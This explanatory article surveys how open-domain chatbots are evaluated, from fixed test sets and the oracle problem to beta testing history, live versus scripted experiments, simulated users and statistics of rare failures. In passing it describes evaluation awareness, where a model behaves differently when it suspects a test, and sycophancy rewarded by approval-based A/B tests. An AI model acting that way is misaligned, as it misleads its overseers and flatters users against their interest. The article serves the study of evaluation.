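# Evaluating open-domain conversational AI: the limits of fixed test sets and the use of public alpha and beta testing

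## What an open-domain conversational system is and why it is hard to test

An open-domain conversational system is a program that converses on any subject the user raises, with no single task that defines success. ChatGPT is the best-known example. People ask such a program about their taxes, have it draft a wedding speech, paste in an error message they don't understand, or talk to it for company, and the developer does not choose the mix of uses.

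Older and narrower chatbots do one job. A program that books flights, for example, needs a departure city, a destination and a date, which designers call slots, and it asks questions until the user has filled them. A tester knows what success is (the right ticket), can list the awkward cases (a return date before the departure, a city with two airports) and can check the outcome by looking at the booking. *Evaluating Chatbots to Promote Users’ Trust* (Srivastava, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a rule-based chatbot, which has a finite set of possible replies, from one built on a large language model (a program that learns from a large amount of text to predict what comes next), which has an infinite set. The paper also reports a small trial from the summer of 2023, in which a student intern asked ChatGPT for the capitals of US states, changing the state and the name of the person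 asking. ChatGPT always got the capital right, but the rest of the reply varied, and when the name was one common among African Americans it offered to talk about civil rights. The student then built a rule-based chatbot for the same job, which gave the right capitals and ignored the names but could do nothing else.

Either kind of program can be tested with a fixed test set, which is a list of inputs, often with reference answers, that someone writes once and reuses to score every system. Testing a model on stored inputs before anyone uses it is called offline evaluation. This works well for the flight-booking program but has several problems for a program that must answer anything.

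### The number of possible messages

Language models handle text as word pieces, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. Take a vocabulary of 50,000 pieces and a message of 20 pieces, roughly a sentence. Each place in the message allows 50,000 choices, so the number of possible messages is

50,000²⁰ = 5²⁰ × 10⁸⁰ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁹³,

or about 10⁹⁴. Most of these are gibberish that nobody will ever type, but discarding the gibberish doesn't help much. Suppose only ten pieces could sensibly come next at each place. That still leaves 10²⁰ messages, and a test set of a billion would cover one in a hundred billion of them. All this concerns a single message, whereas the system's reply depends on the earlier turns too. Ten user messages of the same length take the first figure to about 10⁹⁴⁰, without counting anything the system said in between.

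Software testers often work with programs that have too many possible inputs to try them all. A program that multiplies two 64-bit numbers, for example, has more than 10³⁸. Testers divide the inputs into classes that the program handles alike, then try a few from each class and a few at the boundaries. They can do this because they know how the program works. If one branch of the code handles every negative number, they can test one negative number in place of the rest. Nobody knows how to define such classes for a language model. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) calls the behaviour of these models "extraordinarily sensitive to input phrasing" and adds that failures can be sparse and subtle, so testers often need millions of inputs to gain real confidence. *Multi-Level Testing of Conversational AI Systems* (Masserini, 2026) points out that users can phrase the same request in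 a practically unlimited number of ways.

It is also unclear when to stop testing. For conventional programs, engineers can at least measure what share of the code their tests have run. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) found no widely accepted measure of enough testing for agents, which are language-model systems that use tools and take actions. Practitioners set their own thresholds for each project. A sample of a few thousand conversations will almost always miss a failure that occurs in one conversation in a million.

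### No single right answer

A test needs a way to tell right results from wrong ones. Engineers call this a test oracle, and they call the difficulty of finding one the oracle problem. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, trace the term "test oracle" to work by William Howden in 1978. They define an oracle as a function that takes a record of what the tester did and how the program responded, and returns true or false (for some records it may return nothing). Compared with an imaginary oracle that is always right, a real oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. In general, no test oracle is both sound and complete.

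Suppose a user asks how to tell a friend that his business plan is bad. If the test set holds one good reference answer and the oracle requires an exact match, the oracle is sound but incomplete, since it rejects every other good reply. If the tester loosens the oracle to count shared words instead, some bad replies pass. *Bridging HCI and AI Research for the Evaluation of Conversational SE Assistants* (Richards and Wessel, 2025) illustrates this with two replies from a programming assistant. The incorrect one scores high on BLEU, a common measure of word overlap with a reference, and the correct one scores low because of its phrasing.

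Better similarity measures would not solve this problem, because often nobody has decided what the program should do. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers often describe the behaviour they want only at a high level, as "helpful" or "harmless", and Terragni notes that human labellers may not agree on what a correct output looks like. Barr and colleagues, writing about ordinary software, concluded that when no automatic oracle is adequate, the last resort is a person who knows the informal expectations. Testers of open-domain conversation very often have to rely on human judgement from the start. This is a large part of why developers turn to the public, who can supply more judgements than any testing department could.

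Terragni recommends metamorphic testing as a partial way round this problem. It checks whether the answers to related inputs stand in the right relation, not whether either answer is correct. If a tester paraphrases a question, for example, the answer should stay the same. His group collected 191 such relations from the research literature, implemented 36 of them and ran about 560,000 tests on three language models. The average failure rate was 18 per cent, but when the researchers checked 937 of the reported failures by hand, only about 62 per cent were genuine. The method takes little effort, and a rise in the failure rate may be informative even when many of the reported failures are false. But it works best on tasks such as classifying a review as positive or negative, where testers can say in advance what should stay constant. This is much harder to specify in open-ended conversation,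 such as when comparing two replies to a grieving widow.

The same message does not always get the same reply, because a language model normally picks each word piece partly at random. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that commercial services still give varying answers even with the randomness setting at zero, where the replies should be identical. The main cause, according to a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, is that servers process requests in batches whose size changes with the load. The same test can therefore pass once and fail later without any change to the model, so the tester has to repeat it and estimate how often it passes.

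### Conversations that branch

Each reply from the system changes what the user says next. Suppose that in a stored dialogue, a user mentions a headache, the old system asks how long it has lasted, and the user answers "three days". Given the same opening, the new system recommends a glass of water and asks nothing. If the tester then feeds it the next stored line, "three days" answers a question the new system didn't ask, so the system's response is no evidence of how it treats people with headaches.

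Testers can cut the stored dialogue after a chosen user message, leaving a conversation prefix, and grade only the next reply. This keeps the test coherent, but it measures one step at a time and cannot detect a conversation that goes wrong gradually. Collections of user messages with no reference replies have a related limitation. Richards and Wessel point out that real users ask follow-up questions about what the assistant has just told them, and that nobody can write those questions before the assistant replies. They propose simulated users, which are models instructed to play the human side of the conversation. A simulated user can respond to whatever the system says, but the tester must then judge how closely it resembles a person. Scripted scores can mispredict how a system performs with live users, as one would expect if much of a conversation's quality depends on turns that scripts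 don't include.

### Shifting uses and leaked tests

A fixed test set also goes out of date. People bring new events, slang and purposes to a conversational system, and they learn from one another what it can do. Terragni observes that new applications are appearing faster than people can build benchmarks for them. A test set that matched real use well when it was written will match it less well two years later, and its scores will not show the difference.

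A published test set can also end up in a model's training data, because developers train language models on text from the web. So can forum posts and tutorials that reproduce its questions and answers. A model trained on the answers can repeat them without being able to solve a new problem of the same kind. This problem, called contamination, inflates scores, and outsiders can seldom measure by how much because they cannot inspect the training data. Keeping the test secret helps, but it prevents outsiders from checking the test, and the test still loses its value if developers repeatedly adjust the model until it does well. A model may also recognise that it is probably being tested and behave differently as a result, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

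### What a fixed test set does well

Fixed test sets are still useful. They cost less than user studies, and a developer can run one overnight without exposing the public to bad replies. Every system gets the same inputs, so a difference in scores cannot come from one system getting easier questions, though it can still come from chance or contamination. The *Standard Glossary of Terms used in Software Testing*, published by the software tester certification board ISTQB, defines a benchmark test as one used to compare systems with each other or with a standard. Richards and Wessel value quantitative benchmarks because developers who make many small changes need to know quickly whether each one helped.

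Fixed tests work best for catching failures that somebody has already found. Once a developer knows that a certain kind of message produces dangerous medical advice, a few hundred such messages will show whether the next version does it again. Engineers call this regression testing. The oracle problem also largely disappears when the answer can be checked, as in arithmetic or in code that either runs or doesn't. But fixed tests cannot find failures that the people who wrote them never thought of.

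### Alpha tests, beta tests and their relatives

The computer industry has long relied on trial use to find failures that nobody thought of. The terms "alpha test" and "beta test" come from IBM. According to the entry *beta* in the Jargon File, an old dictionary of programmers' slang, IBM first used an A-test and a B-test for hardware. The A-test checked whether a product was feasible and manufacturable before the company committed to it, and the B-test showed that the engineering model worked as specified. In the early 1960s the terms passed to software, where an alpha test meant testing the separate modules and a beta test meant the first trial of the whole system. Neither term yet meant giving the program to customers.

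Programmers were already relying on users to find bugs around 1960. In *Earliest Programming Group* (Palmer and Mokotoff, 2009), published nearly half a century later, Gary Mokotoff recalls that he and a colleague tested the original Autocoder, a programming tool of 1960, by giving it to an IBM data centre, where the staff told them from time to time what had broken. IBM began formal testing of its programs after a customer sent it a harsh criticism of them. At a conference in New Hampshire in June 1961, the company's division presidents ordered the departments that tested machines to test programs too. Jack Palmer remembers "alpha tests" of the System/360 computers by early 1964.

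An alpha test is an early trial, traditionally by the developer's own staff, and a beta test is a trial of a nearly finished system by outside users in ordinary conditions. The ISTQB glossary distinguishes them by location. Alpha testers work at the developer's site but do not belong to the development team, and beta testers work somewhere else. Raymond Chen of Microsoft similarly remembers that alpha builds never left the building, while beta builds went to a few trusted testers who wrote detailed bug reports. By the time he described this in *Windows Confidential*, the distinction had weakened. Microsoft had filled all 75,000 places in one public beta within a day, and Chen suspected that most of the takers wanted the software more than they wanted to test it. AI companies now use both words loosely. An "alpha" may involve invited or volunteer users from outside the company, and a "beta"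 may be a product that anyone can open in a browser. The label is therefore a less reliable guide than who took part and what the developer could still change.

Two other methods involve members of the public, who may not know they are part of a test. In an A/B test, a developer gives randomly chosen users different versions and compares what they do or how they rate them. *Standard Glossary of Terms Used in Software Testing Release Notes* (Hamburg and Born, 2022) defines it as a statistical method for determining which of two systems performs better. Random assignment strengthens the comparison because the two groups then differ only by chance and by the version they received. The method's weakness is in how "better" is measured. If the measure is user approval, the test may reward sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of truth or the user's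 interest.

A staged rollout releases the new version to a growing share of users, and the developer can stop or reverse it. Google's *Canarying Releases* describes the first step, a partial and time-limited deployment that engineers evaluate before continuing the rollout. During the rollout, the developer monitors production traffic, the conversations that real users have with a released system. In red teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail, either before or after release.

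### What beta testing takes for granted

Conventional beta testing depends on three conditions that practitioners seldom needed to state. The program has a specification, so a tester can identify departures from it. Faults are reproducible, so a developer who follows the steps in a report sees what the tester saw. And once the developer has found the faulty code, a patch removes the fault. Chen gives a large-scale example, in which Microsoft developed nearly 2,000 fixes from half a million comments on one public beta. The fixes amounted to only 0.4 per cent of the number of comments, but each addressed a specific problem.

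Language models do not meet the first condition well. *AI Is Not Software* notes that nobody lists the features of a new model and then implements them, so there is no specification in the usual sense. Developers write down general aims, but two careful readers can disagree about whether a given reply was "helpful", so a user's complaint may be a bug report or a difference of taste.

A bad reply from a chatbot cannot always be reproduced. Srivastava and colleagues list reproducibility among the open problems of chatbot testing, because the behaviour of deployed chatbots changes with usage and time. A developer who has kept the whole conversation and the exact version of the model can rerun the conversation, perhaps a thousand times, to estimate how often the bad reply appears. But a single rerun without the bad reply does not show that the user who reported it was mistaken.

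The assumption that faults can be patched holds up worst. *Why your boss isn't worried about AI* argues that the public has correctly learned from the software industry that bugs can be fixed, but that people are misled when they apply this lesson to systems like ChatGPT. Terragni explains that in classical software a failing test points to a place in the code, whereas the cause of a model's failure may lie among billions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The developer can filter the output, reword the standing instructions or train the model further. A filter may block the reported sentence but miss a paraphrase of it. Further training changes parameters that the model uses for all its replies, so it can disturb replies to unrelated messages. The developer must then test those replies again, which is as difficult as it was the first time.

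## Experiments comparing scripted tests with live conversation

A scripted test is useful to the extent that it predicts what happens when people talk to the system. Researchers have checked this by testing the same systems with scripts and in live conversation, or by asking a model the same questions directly and through a person. The results are not all consistent, partly because the teams defined success differently.

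### Word overlap and human judgement

In the mid-2010s, researchers often scored chatbots with measures borrowed from machine translation. The best known is BLEU, the word-overlap measure whose failings Richards and Wessel illustrated. In its usual form it finds what share of the single words, pairs, triples and runs of four in a program's reply also occur in the reference, then combines the results:

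BLEU = b × (P₁ × P₂ × P₃ × P₄)^¼

Here P₁ is the share of single words that match, P₂ is the share of word pairs that match, and so on, and b is a penalty for replies that are too short. The formula multiplies the shares, so a single zero makes the whole score zero unless the researcher adds a small constant. The measure suits translation better than conversation because two good translations of a sentence usually have many words in common.

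*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example of a good reply getting a bad score. One friend suggests seeing a movie. The reference reply is "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active", and the program's reply is "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!" Both replies are reasonable, but the program's scores zero because it shares no words with the reference.

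Liu and colleagues then asked 25 volunteers from a computer science department to rate replies from 1 to 5, and dropped two whose ratings agreed poorly with the rest. The volunteers rated 100 replies to casual messages from Twitter and 100 from technical discussions of the Ubuntu operating system. BLEU's ranking of the Twitter replies correlated with the volunteers' ranking at 0.34, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. The correlation for the Ubuntu replies was 0.12, which could easily be chance. Disagreement among the volunteers doesn't explain these low correlations, because when the researchers split them at random into two groups, the groups' ratings correlated at about 0.95. BLEU also gave lower scores to replies whose length differed a lot from the reference, but this difference had no significant effect on the volunteers' ratings.

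Those volunteers read single replies without talking to the programs. In *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022) compared overlap scores with ratings from people who had just chatted with the system. Across ten chatbots the correlation for BLEU was −0.88, so chatbots with more overlap tended to get worse ratings. The ten were five designs, each with and without an invented personality, so the exact figure deserves little weight. Still, a developer using BLEU to choose among them would probably have done worse than by picking at random.

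### Meena and the DSTC9 challenge

A scripted test can be scored by human judges instead of an overlap score. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) at Google ran both this kind of test and a live one on Meena, a chatbot trained on 40 billion words of social media conversation. For the scripted test, they collected 1,477 conversation openings of one to three turns. Each chatbot supplied the next reply, and five paid workers judged whether it made sense and, if so, whether it was specific to the conversation. The final score was the average of the percentage judged sensible and the percentage judged specific.

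The second question was meant to catch evasive programs. The team built a dummy chatbot that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Its replies made sense 70 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for Microsoft's chatbot DialoGPT. But none of the dummy's replies were specific, so its final score was 35 per cent, below DialoGPT's 51 per cent.

In the live test, paid workers chatted with each chatbot about whatever they liked for 14 to 28 turns and judged each of its replies by the same two questions. The team collected 100 conversations for each version of Meena. The two tests gave very similar results. DialoGPT scored 51 per cent on the scripted test and 48 per cent live, while people who took the chatbot's place scored 82 per cent on the scripted test and 86 per cent live.

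On this evidence, live testing added little, but both tests graded one reply at a time, so neither could detect a conversation that went wrong gradually. Finch and Choi (2020), in *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation*, still called it a hypothesis that live tests are more reliable. In the same year, Shikib Mehri and Maxine Eskenazi found that systems like Meena matched people on single replies but did worse than people when judges considered the whole dialogue.

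Both of them helped to organise a competition that tested this further, the ninth Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC9). *Interactive Evaluation of Dialog Track at DSTC9* (Mehri, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes its two parts. In the scripted part, 33 entries each replied to the same 100 stored conversations, and paid workers rated the replies from 1 to 5. Scores ran from 3.88 to 4.28, but the top 27 entries were within 0.17 points of one another, and three tied for first place.

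For the live part, the organisers put 11 systems on a website and spent $2,500 on Facebook advertisements to attract visitors. Visitors typed to the systems, whereas Amazon's earlier Alexa Prize had let Alexa users talk to research chatbots by voice. The visitors were unpaid, which the organisers preferred because people who are paid to chat may do the minimum, while volunteers can leave when they lose interest. Removing offensive dialogues left 4,651 conversations, and paid workers read and rated a sample of about 200 for each system. The scores ran from 3.60 to 4.15, a wider spread than in the scripted test, even though there were only a third as many systems. A system's average conversation length correlated with its rating at 0.94, so the volunteers seem to have stayed longer with the better systems.

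Mehri and colleagues conclude that live testing better indicates what a system can do. The wider spread of scores in the live test supports this only in part, since the two parts had different entrants and the workers answered different questions in each. The same team's two systems also took the top places in both parts, so the scripted test would have been enough to find the winner, though it was much worse at separating the other systems.

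The live scores may also be too high. The organisers rated only conversations of at least four turns, which excluded 1,691 of the 4,651. Some visitors in the excluded conversations may have left because the system's first replies were bad, and a developer would most want to see those conversations.

### The same questions with and without a person

A more direct comparison keeps the questions fixed and changes who asks them. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) took 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a widely used fixed test set. They put each question 50 times to two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. They also recruited 650 people online and gave them the same questions.

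Each person answered a few questions alone, as a control, and nine with one of the two models. The researchers chose the model and the batch of questions at random. Participants had to send the chatbot at least one message per question but could otherwise use it however they liked. Half tried each question themselves before opening the chatbot, and the other half went straight to it. Everyone received $5, plus ten cents for each correct answer.

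Benchmarks usually tell the model to reply with a single letter. Accuracy measured that way differed from the accuracy of people using the same model by 21 percentage points on average. When the researchers let the model answer in its own words, as a chatbot would, the difference fell to 10 points. So about half of the difference came from the single-letter format, which testers can fix without involving users.

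The remaining error was large enough to matter. In mathematics, people using GPT-4o did significantly better than people working alone but significantly worse than GPT-4o alone. The gap between the models also shrank when people used them. When the models answered alone in their own words, GPT-4o beat Llama by 25 points on average, but people using GPT-4o beat people using Llama by only 9 points if they went straight to the chatbot and 5 if they tried the question first. A company choosing between a cheap model and an expensive one might reasonably decide differently after seeing the results with users.

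The scripted results also poorly predicted which questions users would get wrong. Across questions, the correlation between the model's accuracy when tested alone and its users' accuracy was about 0.45. The researchers calculated that it would have been between 0.88 and 0.94 if the two had been measuring the same thing.

Chang and colleagues examined more than 300 conversations in which a user working with GPT-4o got a question wrong that GPT-4o on its own had answered correctly all 50 times. GPT-4o gave the user the right answer in only 36 per cent of these conversations, so most of the errors did not come from users ignoring good advice. It gave a wrong answer in 21 per cent and no clear answer in 43 per cent.

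In 69 per cent of these conversations, the user's first real message did not closely copy the question. People often asked a related question that left out information the model needed. In one test question, for example, a number rounds to 500 and the task is to pick which of four numbers it could not have been. If the user leaves out the four options, which a benchmark always includes, almost any number outside a certain range is a correct answer. Only 34 per cent of all the conversations followed the pattern assumed in benchmark testing, in which the user copies the question, the model answers and the user accepts the answer.

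Users also sometimes reached the right answer when the model alone almost always failed. In 49 per cent of these conversations, GPT-4o gave the correct answer, apparently because of how the user had asked. Some users also recognised a wrong answer and corrected it, especially with Llama, which made more mistakes. People using Llama did better than Llama alone on 44 per cent of the questions and worse on 39 per cent. A scripted test can therefore underestimate a weak model as well as overestimate a strong one.

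The experiment is limited evidence about ordinary use. Participants answered exam questions chosen by someone else, and GPT-4o itself classified the conversations. Both models date from 2024. A newer model would make fewer mistakes of its own, but it would still have to detect when a user had left out information and prompt for it.

### Requests spread over several turns

People often begin with a vague request and add details later. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how this affects a model's performance. They took 600 instructions from existing tests, covering six kinds of work such as writing code and summarising documents, and split each into pieces that together carried the same information.

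One instruction is an arithmetic problem about a boy who makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes, and wants 60. He gains 12 an hour, so he needs five hours. In the split version, the simulated user first asks only how long the boy will take to get ready, then adds the other facts one at a time. A model that answers before learning about the melting will get three hours, and may then try to adjust that answer when it should start again.

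The researchers ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models. Performance fell by 39 per cent on average when the request arrived in pieces. When the models received all the pieces at once as a list, performance stayed at 95 per cent of the original, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

Because they ran each conversation ten times, the researchers could separate a model's ability from its consistency. They measured ability by the 90th percentile of the scores for an instruction, and unreliability by the difference between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Spreading out the request lowered ability by 16 per cent and raised unreliability by 112 per cent. Good and bad runs of the same instruction were now about 50 points apart on a 100-point scale. Most of these models could still do the task, but not reliably. Turning the randomness setting to zero made single-turn answers much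 steadier but helped little when the request was spread out.

Laban and colleagues found that models proposed full answers too early, filled gaps with assumptions and then relied on their own earlier attempts. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested the last of these explanations by editing finished conversations. They used the same set-up with five models, some much newer. In 977 of 2,989 comparisons, the model did clearly worse when the request came in pieces. For 237 of these failures, they replaced one of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged" and replayed the user's remaining messages.

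In 64 per cent of the 237 conversations, at least one such replacement improved the final result. Some of that improvement would have come from running the conversation again, but in a check on one model, the editing itself produced a further gain. Blanking out all earlier replies, good and bad, in every conversation raised scores by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model's earlier replies therefore sometimes worsen its results, but they account for only part of the loss.

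Access to documents does not remove the problem either. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (2026) reports that performance fell with every search method tested, partly because a question asked in pieces leads the search to different documents. On *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a test built from real patients' questions, GPT-5's score also fell, from 75 out of 100 on the first question of a conversation to 59 on the next. The later questions are different and may be harder, so this drop is weaker evidence than results from experiments that hold the task constant.

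In all the experiments with split requests, a model played the user. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) objects that the simulated users in the original experiment kept supplying facts but never corrected the model's false assumptions, as a real person might. This could make models look worse than they do with real users. Laban and colleagues expected their simulation to make models look better, because the simulated user never strayed from the subject and always supplied everything in the end. Both points are plausible, and only tests with real users can show which matters more.

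### Simulated users compared with real ones

*ChatBench* allows a direct check because it contains real conversations about the same questions. Chang and colleagues had GPT-4o play the user and compared the resulting accuracy with that of real people on 159 questions. They then trained the simulator on real conversations about the other 237 questions and repeated the comparison. The table gives the correlation between simulated and real users' per-question accuracy (higher is better) and the average error (lower is better).

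| Way of predicting real users' accuracy | Correlation (GPT-4o / Llama) | Average error (GPT-4o / Llama) |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, single-letter answers | 0.30 / 0.21 | 0.31 / 0.40 |
| Model alone, free answers | 0.49 / 0.61 | 0.20 / 0.20 |
| Simulated user, untrained | 0.41 / 0.39 | 0.19 / 0.23 |
| Simulated user, trained on real conversations | 0.63 / 0.65 | 0.15 / 0.17 |

Overall, the untrained simulator was no better than asking the model directly, without a user. It failed mainly because it did not make the mistakes people make, so it predicted perfect accuracy on far too many questions. Training helped considerably, but it required thousands of conversations with real people, and the researchers tested the trained simulator only on more questions of the same kind.

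Two experiments from 2026 used τ-bench, a test of AI customer service agents. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulated users work through the same 165 tasks with the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulators. The simulators were easier to serve. Nearly a third of the people's messages were short, compared with 1 per cent of GPT-4o's when it played the customer, and GPT-4o was polite about three times as often. Simulators also tended to give details at the start and seldom complained when the agent made a mistake.

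More capable models were not reliably better at imitating customers. When the researchers gave one simulator a description of how people behave, some of its behavior became more human, but it resembled people less overall.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's success rate with a simulated customer was too low on some tasks and too high on others, compared with its success rate with people. They chose 18 tasks on which the simulated rate ranged evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, averaging 50. With people in the United States, the agent succeeded 31 per cent of the time on the tasks where it had always failed with the simulator, but only 39 per cent of the time on those where it had succeeded 60 per cent of the time. Because such errors partly cancelled out, the overall average with people was 45.2 per cent, close to the simulated average.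 Some of these differences are to be expected, because the researchers sorted the tasks by only five simulated runs each, and extreme results tend to become less extreme when repeated.

The differences between groups are harder to explain away. The agent succeeded on 50.6 per cent of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 per cent for speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulator's predictions were also less accurate for the second group. A developer who tested only with simulated customers would not have found these differences.

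Both experiments involved customer service, which has definite goals, so they don't establish how well simulators do in open-domain conversation. Zhou and colleagues say their findings may not apply to open-ended social talk. They recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and having people repeat a smaller set of the tasks.

### Small talk and the repeatability of live ratings

Gabriel Skantze and Seza Doğruöz object that live testing is also limited, because people told to "chat about anything" produce a narrow kind of small talk. They call this the open-domain paradox. People with no reason to talk to a program, and no history with it, tend to fall back on hobbies and pleasantries. In one published sample from DSTC9, a user and the winning system discuss a video game and musical instruments, which is poor evidence of how the system would handle questions about a tax return or a worrying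 symptom.

The objection is also relevant to Meena's results. Many of the scripted openings were small talk, such as "How are you?" and "Do you like cats?" If the workers in the live test mostly made small talk too, the close agreement between the two tests is unsurprising and may not hold for other uses.

Ji and colleagues showed that careful design can keep live ratings from being too noisy to be useful, which is another old complaint about them. An earlier competition, ConvAI2, had discarded its live results because many of the conversations were senseless or offensive. Ji and colleagues had each worker hold six conversations of at least ten messages and rate each one from 0 to 100 on seven statements, such as whether the chatbot was interesting or repetitive. One of the six chatbots was a decoy that gave random, garbled replies. If a worker's ratings did not clearly separate the decoy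 from the rest, they discarded all of that worker's ratings. They also adjusted for workers who were generally harsh or lenient.

This removed 76 of 249 workers in the first run. The researchers repeated the experiment, and the ten chatbots' overall scores in the two runs correlated at 0.969. Individual workers still disagreed a good deal, but their differences largely cancelled out in the averages. Ratings of how robotic a chatbot seemed were less consistent between runs, with a correlation of 0.646.

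Repeatable ratings are an advance for comparing chatbots, but they do not resolve Skantze and Doğruöz's objection, because ratings should be easy to repeat if everyone has the same sort of conversation. The workers chose varied subjects, and two people with the same set of chatbots picked an identical topic for only 5 per cent of dialogues. When Ji and colleagues set the topic themselves, the chatbots' scores again correlated almost perfectly with those from the first run, at 0.984. That could mean that the ranking holds across subjects, or that chatting about dogs tests much the same skills as chatting about football.

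Testers can get past small talk by giving people a task, as Chang and colleagues did with their exam questions. People then behave more like users with a purpose, but the test covers only purposes the tester thought of.

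## Estimating rare failures from a small sample

Even a test made up of perfectly realistic conversations can miss a serious failure if it is too small. Test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, whereas released models process billions a day (Jones, Tong and colleagues, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025). A developer can therefore conclude little about rare failures from a test that finds none.

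### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a system fails in a proportion p of conversations, and the conversations are independent of one another. Each conversation goes well with probability 1 − p, so n of them in a row go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean conversations, a tester can ask how high p could have been before such a run became unlikely. Taking "unlikely" to mean a 5 per cent chance gives

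(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

and, with natural logarithms on both sides,

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the test cannot show that.

A developer who sees no failures in 3,000 conversations can rule out only failure rates above about 0.1 per cent. At that rate, a billion conversations would include a million failures. Lowering the bound to one in a million requires three million conversations without a failure.

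The same reasoning gives the chance that a beta test will reveal a failure of known frequency. Suppose a failure occurs in one message in a million, and the beta testers send 200,000 messages. The chance that it appears at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18.

So the developer has an 82 per cent chance of never seeing the failure during the beta test, though after release it would occur about 1,000 times in every billion messages. The 18 per cent chance of seeing it assumes that somebody notices and reports every occurrence. If only one occurrence in ten led to a report, the developer would have about a 2 per cent chance of hearing about it.

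In practice the bound is usually weaker than 3/n. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) explains why, using methods developed for conventional software. Graders miss some failures, and if a grader catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. Conversations may also resemble one another. If 3,000 conversations come from 300 people who each ask the same sort of thing ten times, the test may provide little more evidence than 300 independent conversations, and the bound rises from 0.1 per cent towards 1 per cent. The evidence also goes out of date when the developer changes the model, its standing instructions or its filters.

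### The older problem of ultra-reliable software

Safety-critical software poses the same problem. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli, and separately Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, argued that testing could not demonstrate the extremely low failure rates that such software needs. A common target for aircraft controls is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, evidence for that rate would require three billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one machine or 340 years on a thousand machines running in parallel.

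The developer of a popular chatbot can collect evidence much faster, because a service that handles a billion messages a day reaches three billion in three days. But those messages come from the public, so users would already have encountered the failures by the time the developer could measure how often they occur.

The number of users also changes which faults matter. Zhao cites a study by Edward Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the faults would each cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. A single customer could ignore such a fault, but it would cause about 200 failures a year if a million customers ran the program continuously.

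For that customer, fixing 100 of these rare faults prevents only 0.02 failures a year, whereas fixing one fault that appears every five years prevents 0.2. The number of bugs a beta test finds is therefore a poor measure of how much more reliable the system has become. For the same reason, Zhao separates testing that looks for faults from testing that estimates how often they will occur in use. A red team that breaks a model 50 times in a day learns a lot about how the model fails, but almost nothing about how often ordinary users will see it fail.

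### Failures that nobody has reported yet

The rule of three treats failure as a single thing. A beta test usually turns up many types, and the developer wants to know how many of the reports still to come will describe something new. *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025) traces the standard answer to Alan Turing, who developed it while working to break the Enigma code in the Second World War. His colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next item will be of a new type is

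N₁ / N

where N is the number of items so far and N₁ is the number of types that have appeared exactly once. If 400 failure reports include 60 types reported once, about 60/400, or 15 per cent, of further reports should be of new types.

One way to see why the formula works is to set aside one of the 400 reports at random. Its type will be missing from the other 399 only if it appears once in the 400, and the chance of this is 60 in 400. The next report to arrive is in almost the same position, so it has about the same chance of being a new type. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses the estimate to analyse arbitrary facts in a model's training data, and cites a mathematical guarantee of its accuracy for items drawn independently from the same source.

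Failure reports often break that condition. One widely shared screenshot can prompt hundreds of reports of the same failure, which lowers the estimate even though the developer has learned nothing about other failures. The estimate also depends on how finely the developer sorts the reports. If there are only a few broad types, almost none will appear just once, and the estimate will fall towards zero even if the system hasn't improved. The 15 per cent is a share of reports and doesn't measure how many new types there are or how serious they are, so one of them could be worse than everything found so far.

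Developers who stop testing when new failure types become scarce may leave others undiscovered. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) illustrates this with a simple model of 1,000 equally common types. The first 1,000 reports should reveal about 632 of them, the next 1,000 another 233, and the third 1,000 only about 85, leaving about 50 unseen. Real failures differ in frequency, so the rarest would take much longer to appear. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimate to situations that appear too rarely in a machine-learning system's data, as well as those that never appear.

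### Forecasting from near misses

These methods count only failures that happened. A tester who has seen none can still measure how close each query came to causing one. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, base a forecast on these measurements.

A query's elicitation probability is the probability that a reply to it shows the behaviour in question. Since replies to the same query vary, a model may refuse a harmful query 99 times and comply on the hundredth. The elicitation probability is then about 0.01, and a tester who reads one reply will almost certainly record the query as safe.

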